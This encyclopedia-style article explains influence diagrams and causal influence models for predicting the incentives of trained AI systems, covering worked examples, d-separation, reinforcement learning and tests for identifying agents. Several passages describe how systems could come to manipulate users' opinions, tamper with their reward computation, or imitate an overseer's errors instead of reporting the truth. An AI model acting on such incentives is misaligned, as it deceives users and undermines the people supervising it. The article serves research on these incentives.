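# Influence diagrams and utility-based models of AI agent incentives

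## What an influence diagram is and how it represents a rational agent

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent a decision, the uncertain facts that bear on it and the outcome the decision maker cares about, and its arrows show how these depend on one another. Decision analysts devised influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people choose well. Since about 2019, AI researchers have also used them to predict what a system trained on some objective would observe, influence or protect if it pursued that objective as well as possible.

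### From decision analysis to AI

Intelligence analysts were the first to apply influence diagrams. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, they used the diagrams in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to put a value on information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. The standard tool at the time was the decision tree, which branches at every choice and uncertain event, and the region had far too many scenarios for a tree. Ten yes-or-no events produce 1,024 branches in a decision tree but need only ten nodes in an influence diagram. The analysts wanted smaller trees with fewer probabilities to assess, and they found that the diagrams also made it easier to talk to experts and policy makers.

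Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date their invention of the influence diagram to the mid-1970s. Their original paper, *Influence Diagrams*, presents it as a description that computers can process and people with no technical training can follow. According to Horvitz's *From the Guest Editor* (2005), the paper circulated as a technical report from 1981 but was not printed in a journal until 2005. Computer scientists were slower to adopt influence diagrams. Pearl's *Influence Diagrams* (2005), a personal history of the subject, attributes this to the lack of a formal basis for features such as the explicit encoding of independence. Researchers in automated reasoning turned instead to Bayesian networks, which are graphs of probabilistic dependence without decisions or utilities. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch later added decisions and utilities belonging to several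 agents, which *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) counts as the first synthesis of causal graphs with game theory.

Researchers at DeepMind developed the use of influence diagrams to study AI incentives. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) gave rules for identifying from a graph which variables an agent could gain from observing or controlling. In a successor paper, *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) wrote that they "invert the perspective" of the older tradition. A decision analyst advises a client, whereas an AI researcher wants to predict the behaviour of a system whose objective somebody else chose.

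### Nodes, arrows and policies

An influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node, usually drawn as a square, is a variable whose value the agent chooses. A chance node, drawn as a circle, is any other feature of the situation. A utility node, drawn as a diamond or an octagon, holds a number, and the agent is assumed to try to maximize its expected value.

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a machine-learning system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a person's fitness. Calorie intake is the decision and fitness is the utility. The right intake depends on how physically active the person is, which the system cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. Physical activity and step count are chance nodes. Solid arrows run from activity to step count, from activity to fitness and from calorie intake to fitness. A dotted arrow runs from step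 count to calorie intake. Arrows into a decision node, like this one, are called information links and show what the agent knows when it chooses. There is no link from activity to calorie intake because the system never observes activity.

The arrows cannot form a loop, so the system cannot observe the resulting fitness before making the recommendation that affects it.

Omitting an arrow from an influence diagram is as much a modelling assumption as including one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine influences the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so they cannot check answers about sunshine against the truth. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the utility node, and adding one would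 describe a different training process.

So far this is only structure. To calculate anything the modeller must also supply, for each node except the decisions, a probability distribution over its values given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The decision nodes stay blank until somebody specifies a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In symbols, a policy π gives a probability π(d | pa) for each decision d and each possible observation pa. Graph, probabilities and policy together fix how likely every outcome is, and so fix the expected utility of the policy:

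V(π) = E[sum of the utility nodes | π]

An optimal policy is one for which V(π) is as high as any policy can make it. There may be several.

### A worked example

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a decision small enough to solve by hand. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The influence diagram is D → X → U, where D is the mouse's choice, X is its position and U is its utility.

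Since the utility is either 1 or 0, the expected utility is the probability of getting the cheese. When the mouse tries to go right, it can get the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left.

Right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

Left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.3

Going right is optimal. Tossing a coin does not help, because a mouse that goes right with probability r has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.4r, which is largest when r is 1.

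More generally, if p is the probability that the mouse moves as intended and q is the probability that the cheese is on the right, the advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which here is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Going right is better when p and q are both above one half. It is also better when both are below one half, because the cheese is then probably on the left and the mouse usually slips in the direction opposite to the one it chose. The graph is the same in every case, so it doesn't determine the best choice without the probabilities.

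If the mouse can smell where the cheese is, the modeller adds a chance node for the cheese's location, with an arrow to utility and an information link to the decision. Two possible smells and two possible moves give four deterministic policies. Always going right still yields 0.7 and always going left 0.3. Following the smell yields 0.75, because the mouse now misses the cheese only when it slips, and going against the smell yields 0.25. Adding the information link therefore changes the optimal policy and raises the best achievable score by 0.05.

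### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

An influence diagram does not have to be causal. For many purposes in decision analysis, its arrows only need to encode correct probabilities. But predicting what an agent would gain from changing something requires a causal diagram, because an action can have the opposite effect from the one a correlation suggests.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic with two treatments, where patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. The doctors give treatment A to patients over 0.8 and treatment B to everybody else. Patients recover on A if their age is below 0.4, and on B only if it is below a lower threshold, say 0.2. In the clinic's records, nobody on A recovers, because everyone who gets it is too old, while a quarter of those on B do. Yet if the doctors gave everyone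 A, 40% would recover, against 20% if they gave everyone B. A system that learned from the records to prefer B would have confused the recovery rate among patients who happened to get a treatment with the effect of giving it. In a causal influence diagram (CID), every arrow represents cause and effect, which rules out this mistake if the modeller has drawn the causes correctly.

A CID is formally based on a structural causal model, which has two kinds of variable. Exogenous variables come from outside the model and account for all the randomness. Each endogenous variable is a fixed function of its parents and its own exogenous variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the simple example of a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how well done the meat is equals the flame times whether there is meat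 on the grill (1 if there is, 0 if not).

An intervention overrides one of these functions and leaves the rest unchanged. If someone uses kerosene and a match to set the flame to low, the meat comes out rare even though the gas is still on high. Setting X to x is written do(X = x), and its effects travel only forwards along the arrows. A soft intervention replaces one function with another without fixing the variable's value, as when someone scatters sand on the ice so that the mouse slips less often.

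A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") combines the two frameworks. It consists of a CID and the functions and probabilities that determine every variable except the decisions. Adding a policy makes it an ordinary structural causal model, on which one can intervene. For the mouse, the exogenous variables are whether it slips and where the cheese is. By holding these fixed, the modeller can ask what would have happened on a particular occasion if the mouse had chosen differently. Suppose the mouse tried to go right, but slipped left and missed cheese that was on the right. If it had tried to go left, the same slip would have taken it right, to the cheese. The modeller could not infer this from the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 alone.

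When a model includes agents, the effect of an intervention depends on its timing. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the agent settles on its policy, which it can adapt to, from those made afterwards, which it can't. For example, if the cheese is moved so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, a mouse that knows of the change goes left and still has an expected utility of 0.7, while one that has already settled on going right has an expected utility of 0.3.

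The definitions of incentives also need the nested counterfactual, which isolates the effect a decision has through a single variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects test scores both directly and through attendance. The nested counterfactual is the score students would get if the lecture were not online but attendance were the same as if it were. In general, U_{X_d} is the utility that results when X takes the value it would have had under decision d and everything else proceeds as it actually did. For a system that recommends posts, the corresponding quantity is the number of clicks its usual posts would get from a user whose opinions a different set of posts had shaped. The mouse's choice affects its utility only through its position, so the effect through position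 is the whole effect.

### d-separation

A graphical test called d-separation shows whether learning one variable would reveal anything about another, given what the agent already knows. It requires no arithmetic. The test covers every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Each run of three consecutive nodes on a path is checked, and it can have one of three patterns.

- **Chain**, as in burglar → alarm → phone call from the security company. The call is evidence of a burglar, but someone who already knows whether the alarm rang learns nothing more about burglars from the call. Observing the middle node blocks the path.
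- **Fork**, as in step count ← physical activity → fitness. Step count and fitness go together because they share a cause. Observing that cause blocks the path.
- **Collider**, as in burglar → alarm ← earthquake. Here the rule reverses. Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated until one hears the alarm; after that, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely, since it accounts for the noise. Observing the middle node, or anything downstream of it such as the phone call, opens the path.

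A single blocked segment blocks the whole path. Two variables are d-separated if the observed variables block every path between them, and d-connected otherwise.

Everitt and colleagues add an estimate of walking distance to their fitness example, which the tracker computes from the step count alone, and apply the test to this estimate. The estimate is connected to fitness through step count and activity, but this path is blocked because the recommending system already has the step count. No other path is open once the system has also fixed its recommendation, so the estimate cannot improve its choice.

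If two variables are d-separated, they are independent under every assignment of probabilities to the graph. If they are d-connected, they are dependent under some assignment, but not necessarily the true one. The graph alone can therefore be enough to show that a piece of information is useless to an agent, but showing that it is useful also requires the actual probabilities and utilities.

### Reinforcement learning as a decision problem

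In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At each step, the agent observes the state and acts, then the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action.

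Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a manager who checks the stock each day, decides whether to reorder and collects the day's profit. If the expected profit is 0.1 a day and γ is 0.9, the discounted total over an endless future is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.

Such a process translates directly into an influence diagram. States become chance nodes, actions become decision nodes with an information link from the current state, and rewards become utility nodes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes choosing a policy to maximise the sum of expected rewards as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, treats the choice of an entire policy as a single decision, so results about diagrams with one decision node can apply to systems that act many times.

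During training, the reward is a signal that an algorithm uses to adjust the system, whereas in the diagram it is the quantity the agent maximises. By drawing the diamond, the modeller makes the easily overlooked assumption that the trained system has a utility function and that this function is the reward.

### What "rational" means

In this literature, a rational agent follows an optimal policy, meaning one that maximises expected utility given the model. An agent can be rational in this sense without being wise or decent, and without reasoning in any recognisable way. Rationality does imply a good deal of knowledge, however. For example, the mouse that goes right has to behave as though it knew how slippery the ice was and where the cheese usually lay.

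Carey and colleagues acknowledge that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly. It doesn't require knowing how the agent works inside, but assumes that the agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. Everitt and colleagues connect this approach to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it were trying to achieve something. A plain causal graph can instead describe the same system purely as a physical process.

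When influence diagrams were used only to give advice, maximisation was the standard the client had accepted, and a client who fell short of it had made a mistake. In a forecast, maximisation is an empirical assumption about the system, which may be false. If a real mouse repeatedly goes left, the modeller may be wrong about the ice or the cheese, or the mouse may not have learned the odds, may want something other than cheese, or may not maximise anything. The calculation that going right is worth 0.7 is correct in all four cases, so we cannot use it to tell which one is true.

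## Drawing the diagram for a system in training

The mouse puzzle supplies its variables, but for a real system in training the modeller has to decide which variables to include, what counts as the decision, what the system observes when it decides, and what the utility node depends on. The modeller can't use the mathematics to check these choices, and two modellers who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

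### Choosing the variables

Kenton and colleagues offer some practical rules for choosing variables. A variable should stand for something an agent could influence or value, such as the posts a recommender system shows or the preferences of its user. The modeller should be able to say how to measure the variable and how to set it, because otherwise it is unclear what it causes. Its values should cover every possibility without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another by definition, as happens when a diagram has one node for the number of clicks and another for whether there were more than ten.

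The arrows are more tightly constrained. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew thirteen diagrams of ways to train AI systems, including the main safety proposals of the time. Their rule is that a directed path should run from X to Y if and only if changing X from outside could change Y. The diagram must also reflect the correlations, so if two variables remain dependent given some others, those others must not d-separate them.

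The modeller still has to choose how much detail to include. In a system that learns from human feedback, for example, the modeller can leave out the learned model of what people want, because the feedback that determines it is already in the diagram. But the modeller has to keep the person's underlying preferences, because they are a common cause of all the feedback. Without them, the diagram would leave similarities in the feedback unexplained.

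Whether a node looks like a utility also depends on which other variables the diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the modeller omits the true utility but includes its parents, the parents will appear to be what the agent values. If the mouse's diagram left out the cheese, the mouse would seem to care about being on the right.

### The decision and what the system observes

The decision can be a single action, a sequence of actions or an entire policy. A single action is enough for a system that answers one question at a time. A system that acts repeatedly can have one decision node per time step, each with its own information links. The modeller can also fix the policies for all later steps, which turns those decisions into chance nodes and leaves only one decision to analyse.

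The action is sometimes the wrong choice for the decision node because the agent doesn't fully control it. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied systems whose actions a supervisor can override. They made the policy the decision node and the action a chance node, with arrows into the action from the policy and the override rule. They also drew an information link from the override rule to the policy, since a system can adapt to overrides during training. Kenton and colleagues objected that a reader could take this link to mean that the system sees each override before it acts. In their version, the individual actions are the decision nodes, the system observes only the state, and the policy is a mechanism variable, which represents how another variable depends on its causes.

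The information links depend on what the system already knows. An agent that knows the rules of its Markov decision process needs only the current state to choose an action. If it doesn't know how its actions change the state or which states earn reward, Everitt and colleagues add chance nodes for these unknowns and information links from past states and rewards, which are evidence about them. If the agent sees only part of the state, such as what a camera shows, the information links come from observations instead of states, and past observations are useful even to an agent that knows the rules.

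### Four training set-ups

*Agent Incentives* has a simple diagram of a supervised predictor, a model that a university trains to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Information links run from high school and gender to the prediction. Arrows also run from the prediction and the true grade to the utility node, which represents accuracy. No arrow runs from the prediction to the grade, so the system can raise its score only by predicting better.

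The recommender system in the same paper makes a one-step decision that does affect the world. The system observes a model of the user's opinions and chooses which posts to show. The posts influence the user's later opinions, and both the posts and the later opinions determine clicks, which are the utility. The diagram therefore has two paths from the decision to the utility, one direct and one through the user's later opinions.

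In a Markov decision process, the same pattern repeats at each time step. State S₁ and action A₁ have arrows to S₂, and S₂ and A₂ have arrows to S₃. Each state Sᵢ also has an arrow to its reward Rᵢ. An early action can affect every later reward through the chain of states. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw three time steps, but the number is arbitrary.

A system trained on a learned model of human approval needs two more kinds of node, one for the person's preferences, which nobody observes directly, and one for the feedback Fᵢ that the person gives at each step. The feedback depends on the preferences and on everything the system has done so far. A reward model M, fitted to the earlier feedback, then scores the current state:

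Rᵢ = M(Sᵢ | F₁, …, Fᵢ₋₁)

An action can now raise later rewards either by leading to states that the reward model scores highly or by changing the feedback the reward model learns from. Unlike the grade predictor, this system can affect the standard that determines its score.

The preferences affect the reward only through the feedback. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues contrast this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine pursue a shared reward that only the person knows. In the diagram for that proposal, an arrow runs directly from preferences to reward, and the machine observes the person's actions but never the reward. The two proposals sound similar when described in words, because in both a machine learns what somebody wants, but the diagrams show that preferences affect the reward differently.

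### What training optimises and what happens in the world

Suppose developers train a system on historical data to predict share prices. Its predictions cannot have affected those prices, so the training diagram has no arrow from prediction to price. Then traders start to follow its predictions, and the prices move. A diagram of the world must now include the arrow, but according to Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, the system continues to act as if its predictions had no effect on prices. Its predictions may cause a crash, but training has given it no incentive to cause one.

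If the developers instead keep training the system on prices recorded after traders have reacted, the arrow belongs in the training diagram as well. A prediction that a company will be worthless within a week could scare off its investors, bankrupt it and receive the maximum score because it came true.

The learning algorithm can also ignore part of what happens during training. Langlois and Everitt state that their diagrams show the causal structure an algorithm optimises, which may differ from the process that generates its data. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the system will next take whichever action it rates highest, even if a supervisor will override that choice, so the corresponding diagram leaves out the overrides. The diagram does include them if the method tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward.

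An incentive analysis starts from a diagram of what training optimises, because training shapes the policy. A diagram of the world is then used to work out what the policy will cause. If the system plans for itself in unfamiliar situations, the analysis also needs a diagram of the system's own beliefs about cause and effect, since it will act on them. Friedl and colleagues therefore keep the true model of the environment separate from the agent's subjective model.

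Once training ends, the utility node no longer corresponds to anything physical, because the policy is frozen and no more reward arrives. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction", but they expect the system to go on acting as if it were maximising its training reward. A modeller who draws the diamond-shaped utility node makes the same assumption.

### Placing utility nodes when several things matter

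Often there is no single number to put in the diamond. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe an antibiotic cares about symptom relief, adverse reactions, length of hospital stay and the patient's eventual welfare, and these affect one another. If each gets its own utility node, the modeller can easily count the same harm twice.

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a principle for such cases. It uses a notion of conditional value, the amount that x adds once y is given:

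u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

The principle is that once a variable's children (its direct effects) are given, nothing else matters to how much value the variable adds, except possibly its own causes. For instance, some patients have a risk factor that makes an adverse reaction more likely. If we already know whether the antibiotic relieved the symptoms and whether it caused a reaction, the risk factor tells us nothing more about the value of having prescribed it. It follows that total value is a sum with one term for each variable:

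u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ u(Xᵢ | children of Xᵢ)

The construction algorithm turns this sum into a diagram. The modeller supplies a causal graph and a list of the variables whose terms are not zero. For each listed variable, the algorithm adds a utility node and draws arrows to it from the variable and its children. In the antibiotic example, relief, reaction, length of stay and welfare each get a utility node, but the antibiotic does not, because it matters only for its effects.

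To see how this avoids double counting, suppose high welfare is worth 10 points, relief 1, a long stay −2 and an adverse reaction −3. A patient who gets relief but also has a reaction and a long stay, and ends up well, scores 10 + 1 − 2 − 3 = 6. The −3 covers only the unpleasantness of the reaction. If the modeller deducted 8 because reactions tend to prolong the stay and damage health, those harms would be counted twice, once at the reaction and again at length of stay and welfare.

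The method also saves work in large graphs. A full table of values for 20 yes-or-no variables has 1,048,576 entries, but if no variable has more than two children, Vassend's procedure needs at most 20 × 2³ = 160.

This requires the graph to include every shared effect of any two variables, a condition called value sufficiency. If the modeller leaves out adverse reactions, the risk factor still matters to the value of prescribing the antibiotic, but the graph has no path that accounts for this. To fix it, the modeller only has to add the missing effect, give it a value and revise the terms for its parents.

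Vassend's principle concerns how a rational person's values ought to fit their causal beliefs. It is a good guide for designing an objective, but programmers don't always follow it when they write reward functions. When the objective already exists, the utility nodes have to match it. If the code penalises a reaction twice, the diagram should too, because the system learns from the score the code computes.

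### Common mistakes

A missing arrow is the hardest mistake to see. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Their diagram has no arrow from the user's changed opinions to the predicted clicks, so they concluded that the system would have no incentive to change opinions. Kenton and colleagues replied that this conclusion depends on how developers obtain the model. If they fit it to past click data, as is common, then the way people's opinions respond to posts affects the model's predictions, which in turn affect what the recommender learns to show. This dependence runs between mechanism variables, so an ordinary diagram doesn't show it. Developers can check for it by repeating the whole process, including fitting the model, with users who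 respond differently, and seeing whether the policy changes. Kenton and colleagues concluded that one can trust a graphical analysis only if no mechanism other than the agents' decision rules depends on another mechanism.

A diagram can't show the difference between two things that are merged into one variable. In the basic Markov decision process, the state includes everything in the environment, even the computer that calculates the reward, so doing the task well and tampering with that computer are both ways of reaching a better state. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues separate them by giving the reward function its own node at each time step. If one conclusion about a node covers both harmless and alarming behaviour, the node probably needs splitting.

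Splitting a system into components can also mislead. In an actor-critic system, one component (the critic) estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) chooses actions based on those estimates. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its estimates. If a diagram treats only the critic as an agent, neither the state nor the reward is on the path from its decision to its utility, so the analysis wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence them. Kenton and colleagues get the right answer from a coarser diagram, in which a single agent chooses actions to maximise reward.

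Feedback loops are hard to draw because the graph has to be acyclic. Posts change opinions, opinions change clicks, and clicks retrain the system that chooses the posts. If each of these has only one node, the modeller has to delete an arrow and leave out a real influence. A node whose name refers to two different times, such as "the user's opinions", is a sign of this problem. The solution is to use separate nodes for the earlier and later values, as the recommender diagram does. Kenton and colleagues allow loops only between mechanism variables, for example when two agents each adapt their policy to the other's.

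Finally, the modeller may draw the designer's goal as if it were the system's. Friedl and colleagues consider a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. They add a node for the engineer's evaluation between the system's answer and the utility. If every training label is right, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" have the same optimal policies in training. Those policies differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no way to favour one equally capable system over another may produce the one that imitates the engineer. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that a system could learn to predict, every fully capable system will imitate them. The modeller's error often appears in the diagram as an arrow into the utility node from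 something nobody measured during training.

### What the diagrams cannot express

The arrows in an influence diagram are fixed. Everitt and colleagues note in *Understanding Agent Incentives* that this makes the diagrams a poor fit when the outcome of one event determines how later events are connected, and that decision trees handle such cases better, though they are much larger. For example, an assistant might be able to read a user's email only if the user agrees. The modeller can still draw the information link and have it carry a blank message when the user refuses, but the graph will then suggest incentives that exist only when the user agrees.

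The graph also leaves out the functions, and sometimes a design's safety depends entirely on them. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents a diagram of an agent with an added safety layer and acknowledges that the same diagram describes the agent without the layer equally well. A follow-up, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), reports that such designs were much harder to draw than expected. It suggests using two diagrams for some of them, to show the role of machine learning more explicitly.

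Other omissions come from treating the system as a rational agent. An analysis of incentives misses inputs crafted to confuse an imperfect system, and the diagrams cannot easily represent a system that starts out pursuing a goal and becomes less goal-directed through accident or self-modification. The diagrams also assume that the agent reasons causally about its choices, which some agents may not do.

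The method needs the right diagram, and often nobody is sure which one that is. Everitt and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for several plausible structures, since reading incentives from a graph takes little work. A conclusion that holds in all of them does not depend on which of them is right.

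## Establishing which part of a system is the agent

Drawing a decision node assumes that something in the system makes decisions. Kenton and colleagues proposed an experimental test of that assumption. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

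### Definitions based on observed behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance leaves open when it is appropriate to treat a thing as an agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system either as a device, by listing which output follows each input, or as an agent, by naming the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as a definition based on compression. If a robot's route through a maze has a thousand turns, "the shortest way to the exit" is a much shorter description than the list of turns, which is evidence that the robot is an agent.

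Kenton and colleagues have two objections to Orseau and colleagues' test. First, the mouse on the ice makes only one choice, left or right. One word already describes that behaviour, so attributing an objective to the mouse can't make the description shorter. Second, observed behaviour can't distinguish the rock from a plug that somebody cut to fit the pipe. Kenton and colleagues' own test handles both cases, but the investigator has to change something in the world and see how the system responds, whereas Orseau and colleagues' test needs only a record of what the system did.

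### Mechanism variables

Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by giving every ordinary variable a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, that describes how the ordinary variable depends on its parents. In the mouse example, D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, X̃ is the iciness of the floor (the probability p that the mouse moves as intended) and Ũ is the distribution of the cheese (the probability q that it is on the right). An arrow from Ũ to D̃ means that changing where the cheese usually lies changes the mouse's decision rule. A graph with both kinds of variable is a mechanised causal graph.

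Causal researchers usually assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, altitude affects temperature in the same way in high countries as in low ones. Decision rules are an exception because they respond to other mechanisms, and the test for agents relies on this.

In a repeated game, an agent can adapt only to lasting changes to mechanisms, while a change to a single round affects only an ordinary variable. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The odds affect the payout in round one, and that payout affects the algorithm's choice rule in round two. If the modeller removes the first round's choice and payout from the graph and merges the mechanisms of the two rounds, an arrow remains from the odds to the choice rule.

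### The procedure

The full procedure has four steps.

1. Fix every variable except V, including the mechanisms, then vary one of the fixed variables, W. If the distribution of V changes, draw an arrow from W to V. Repeat for every ordered pair.
2. For each arrow W̃ → Ṽ between mechanisms, cut the effects of W on its children and check whether Ṽ still responds to W̃. If it does, W matters for its own sake. If it doesn't, W mattered only as a means to something else.
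3. Restore those effects, cut the effects of V on its children instead, and check whether Ṽ stops responding to W̃. If it does, V was responding because of its consequences. An arrow that passes both tests is called terminal.
4. Label V a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and W a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Label everything else a chance node. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

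The cuts have to be lasting changes to mechanisms, so that the system can adapt to them.

For the mouse, the earlier formula for the advantage of going right, (2p − 1)(2q − 1), gives these results:

| Change | Advantage of going right | Mouse's policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.4 | Right |
| Cheese moved (q = 0.1) | −0.4 | Left |
| Ice altered so that the mouse usually slips (p = 0.25) | −0.4 | Left |
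| Cheese awarded by coin toss, wherever the mouse is | 0 | No response to p |
| Position set by coin toss, whatever the mouse chooses | 0 | No response to q |

Moving the cheese or altering the ice reverses the mouse's policy, so there are arrows from both Ũ and X̃ to D̃. The mouse stops responding to the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, which shows that position was only a means. The arrow from Ũ passes the first test automatically because utility has no children to cut. It passes the second because the mouse ignores the cheese's location when its choice doesn't affect where it ends up. The procedure therefore labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance node, which matches the diagram the modeller would have drawn by hand.

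An experiment that makes too small a change could miss all this. If the probability that the cheese is on the right fell only from 0.9 to 0.6, going right would still be better by 0.1, and the mouse would not change its policy. The investigator therefore has to try a wide range of changes before concluding that an arrow is absent.

The procedure can also find several agents in one system. In the actor-critic system described earlier, it finds two agents with different utilities, the actor and the critic. Changing how actions affect the state alters the critic's estimates, but it does not alter the actor's rule while the critic is held fixed, because the actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action.

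### When the procedure gives the right diagram

Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the true diagram under five assumptions. One is that every agent has a decision that affects its own utility, and that no chain of such effects links one agent to another. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning violates this assumption because the person and the machine share a utility, so the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The procedure also fails to detect an agent that can affect its own utility only by influencing another agent's policy.

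Kenton and colleagues regard the other assumptions as more benign, but three of them can easily fail for trained systems. Agents must optimise expected utility in every situation, after every change. A training run that gets stuck on a mediocre policy may produce that policy both before and after a change, so the experiment would miss the arrow. Agents must also choose consistently between equally good policies. Two training runs with different random starting points may choose differently, and the investigator could mistake the difference for a response to the change. Finally, the investigator must be able to make any variable depend on its parents in any way. That is feasible in a simulator, but nobody can set how real people's opinions respond to what they read, so an arrow from that mechanism would reflect the modeller's belief instead of an experimental result. The fifth assumption,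 that terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions, nearly restates the definition.

Weaker assumptions are enough to guarantee that the procedure will find a decision, though it may also report false ones. The graph must include either the utility or a variable between the decision and the utility, and that variable must matter enough to shape behaviour. Some change to the variable's mechanism must also alter the best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to that change.

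The amount of computation required is another obstacle. In the discussion below Kenton and colleagues' online summary of the paper, Kenton estimated that it grows with the square of the number of variables. The mouse's graph has six variables, counting mechanisms, and so 30 ordered pairs. But the basic version of the algorithm repeats each test for every combination of values of the other variables, and for a trained system each change of mechanism may require a new training run. Kenton suggested merging variables to reduce the computation, and expected the merged graph to still show whether an agent is present, but not how many there are. Everitt replied that the main value of the work was conceptual and that practical algorithms were "almost irrelevant" to it. On that view, the procedure is mostly a thought experiment for checking a diagram. It works well for this purpose because a modeller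 who can't say what a supposed agent would do differently if the world changed has no grounds for drawing the square that marks a decision.

Leaving out a variable can change which node looks like the decision, just as it can change which looks like the utility. Suppose a graph includes a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer a factory builds from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. The procedure labels the blueprint a decision and correctness a utility. If the modeller omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this kind of relativity is unavoidable, and that under any definition of agency, whether even a thermostat has it depends on a chosen frame of reference.

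### The training process and the frozen policy

Suppose somebody replaces a heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat alone. The thermostat will still turn the device on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so by itself it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent.

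The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. A system trained on the mouse's task learns to go right. If developers freeze its policy and then move the cheese, the system still goes right, but if they retrain it with the cheese in the new place, it learns to go left. The training process therefore counts as an agent, while the frozen policy generally does not.

If a recommender's diagram implies an incentive to change users' opinions, the prediction is that training favours policies that change opinions in ways that score well on the training objective, and would have favoured other policies if users had responded differently. The deployed recommender may still change opinions even if it cannot adapt, because training selected it for doing so, and showing that a frozen policy is not an agent is therefore no evidence that it is harmless.

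In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A species may grow warmer fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards and how many kinds of change it can handle. These measures are more informative than a yes-or-no judgment of the frozen policy, because some trained systems adapt while in use. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes adaptation a condition of what it calls functional agency, and gives the example of robotic grippers that adjust their policy when part of the hardware responds less well to control.

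### Language models that adapt within a conversation

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, but its replies still depend on everything said earlier in the conversation. If a user says that two commands have swapped effects, the model may swap the commands it issues without retraining.

Whether a language model that changes its behaviour during a conversation counts as adapting its policy depends on how the modeller divides up time. If the whole conversation is one episode, the policy is a fixed rule from transcripts to replies. If each turn is an episode, the rule the model follows in the tenth turn depends on the previous nine, and can respond to what the model has learned about its actions. Treating each turn as an episode is more useful for predicting a deployed system, because it covers changes that happen after training.

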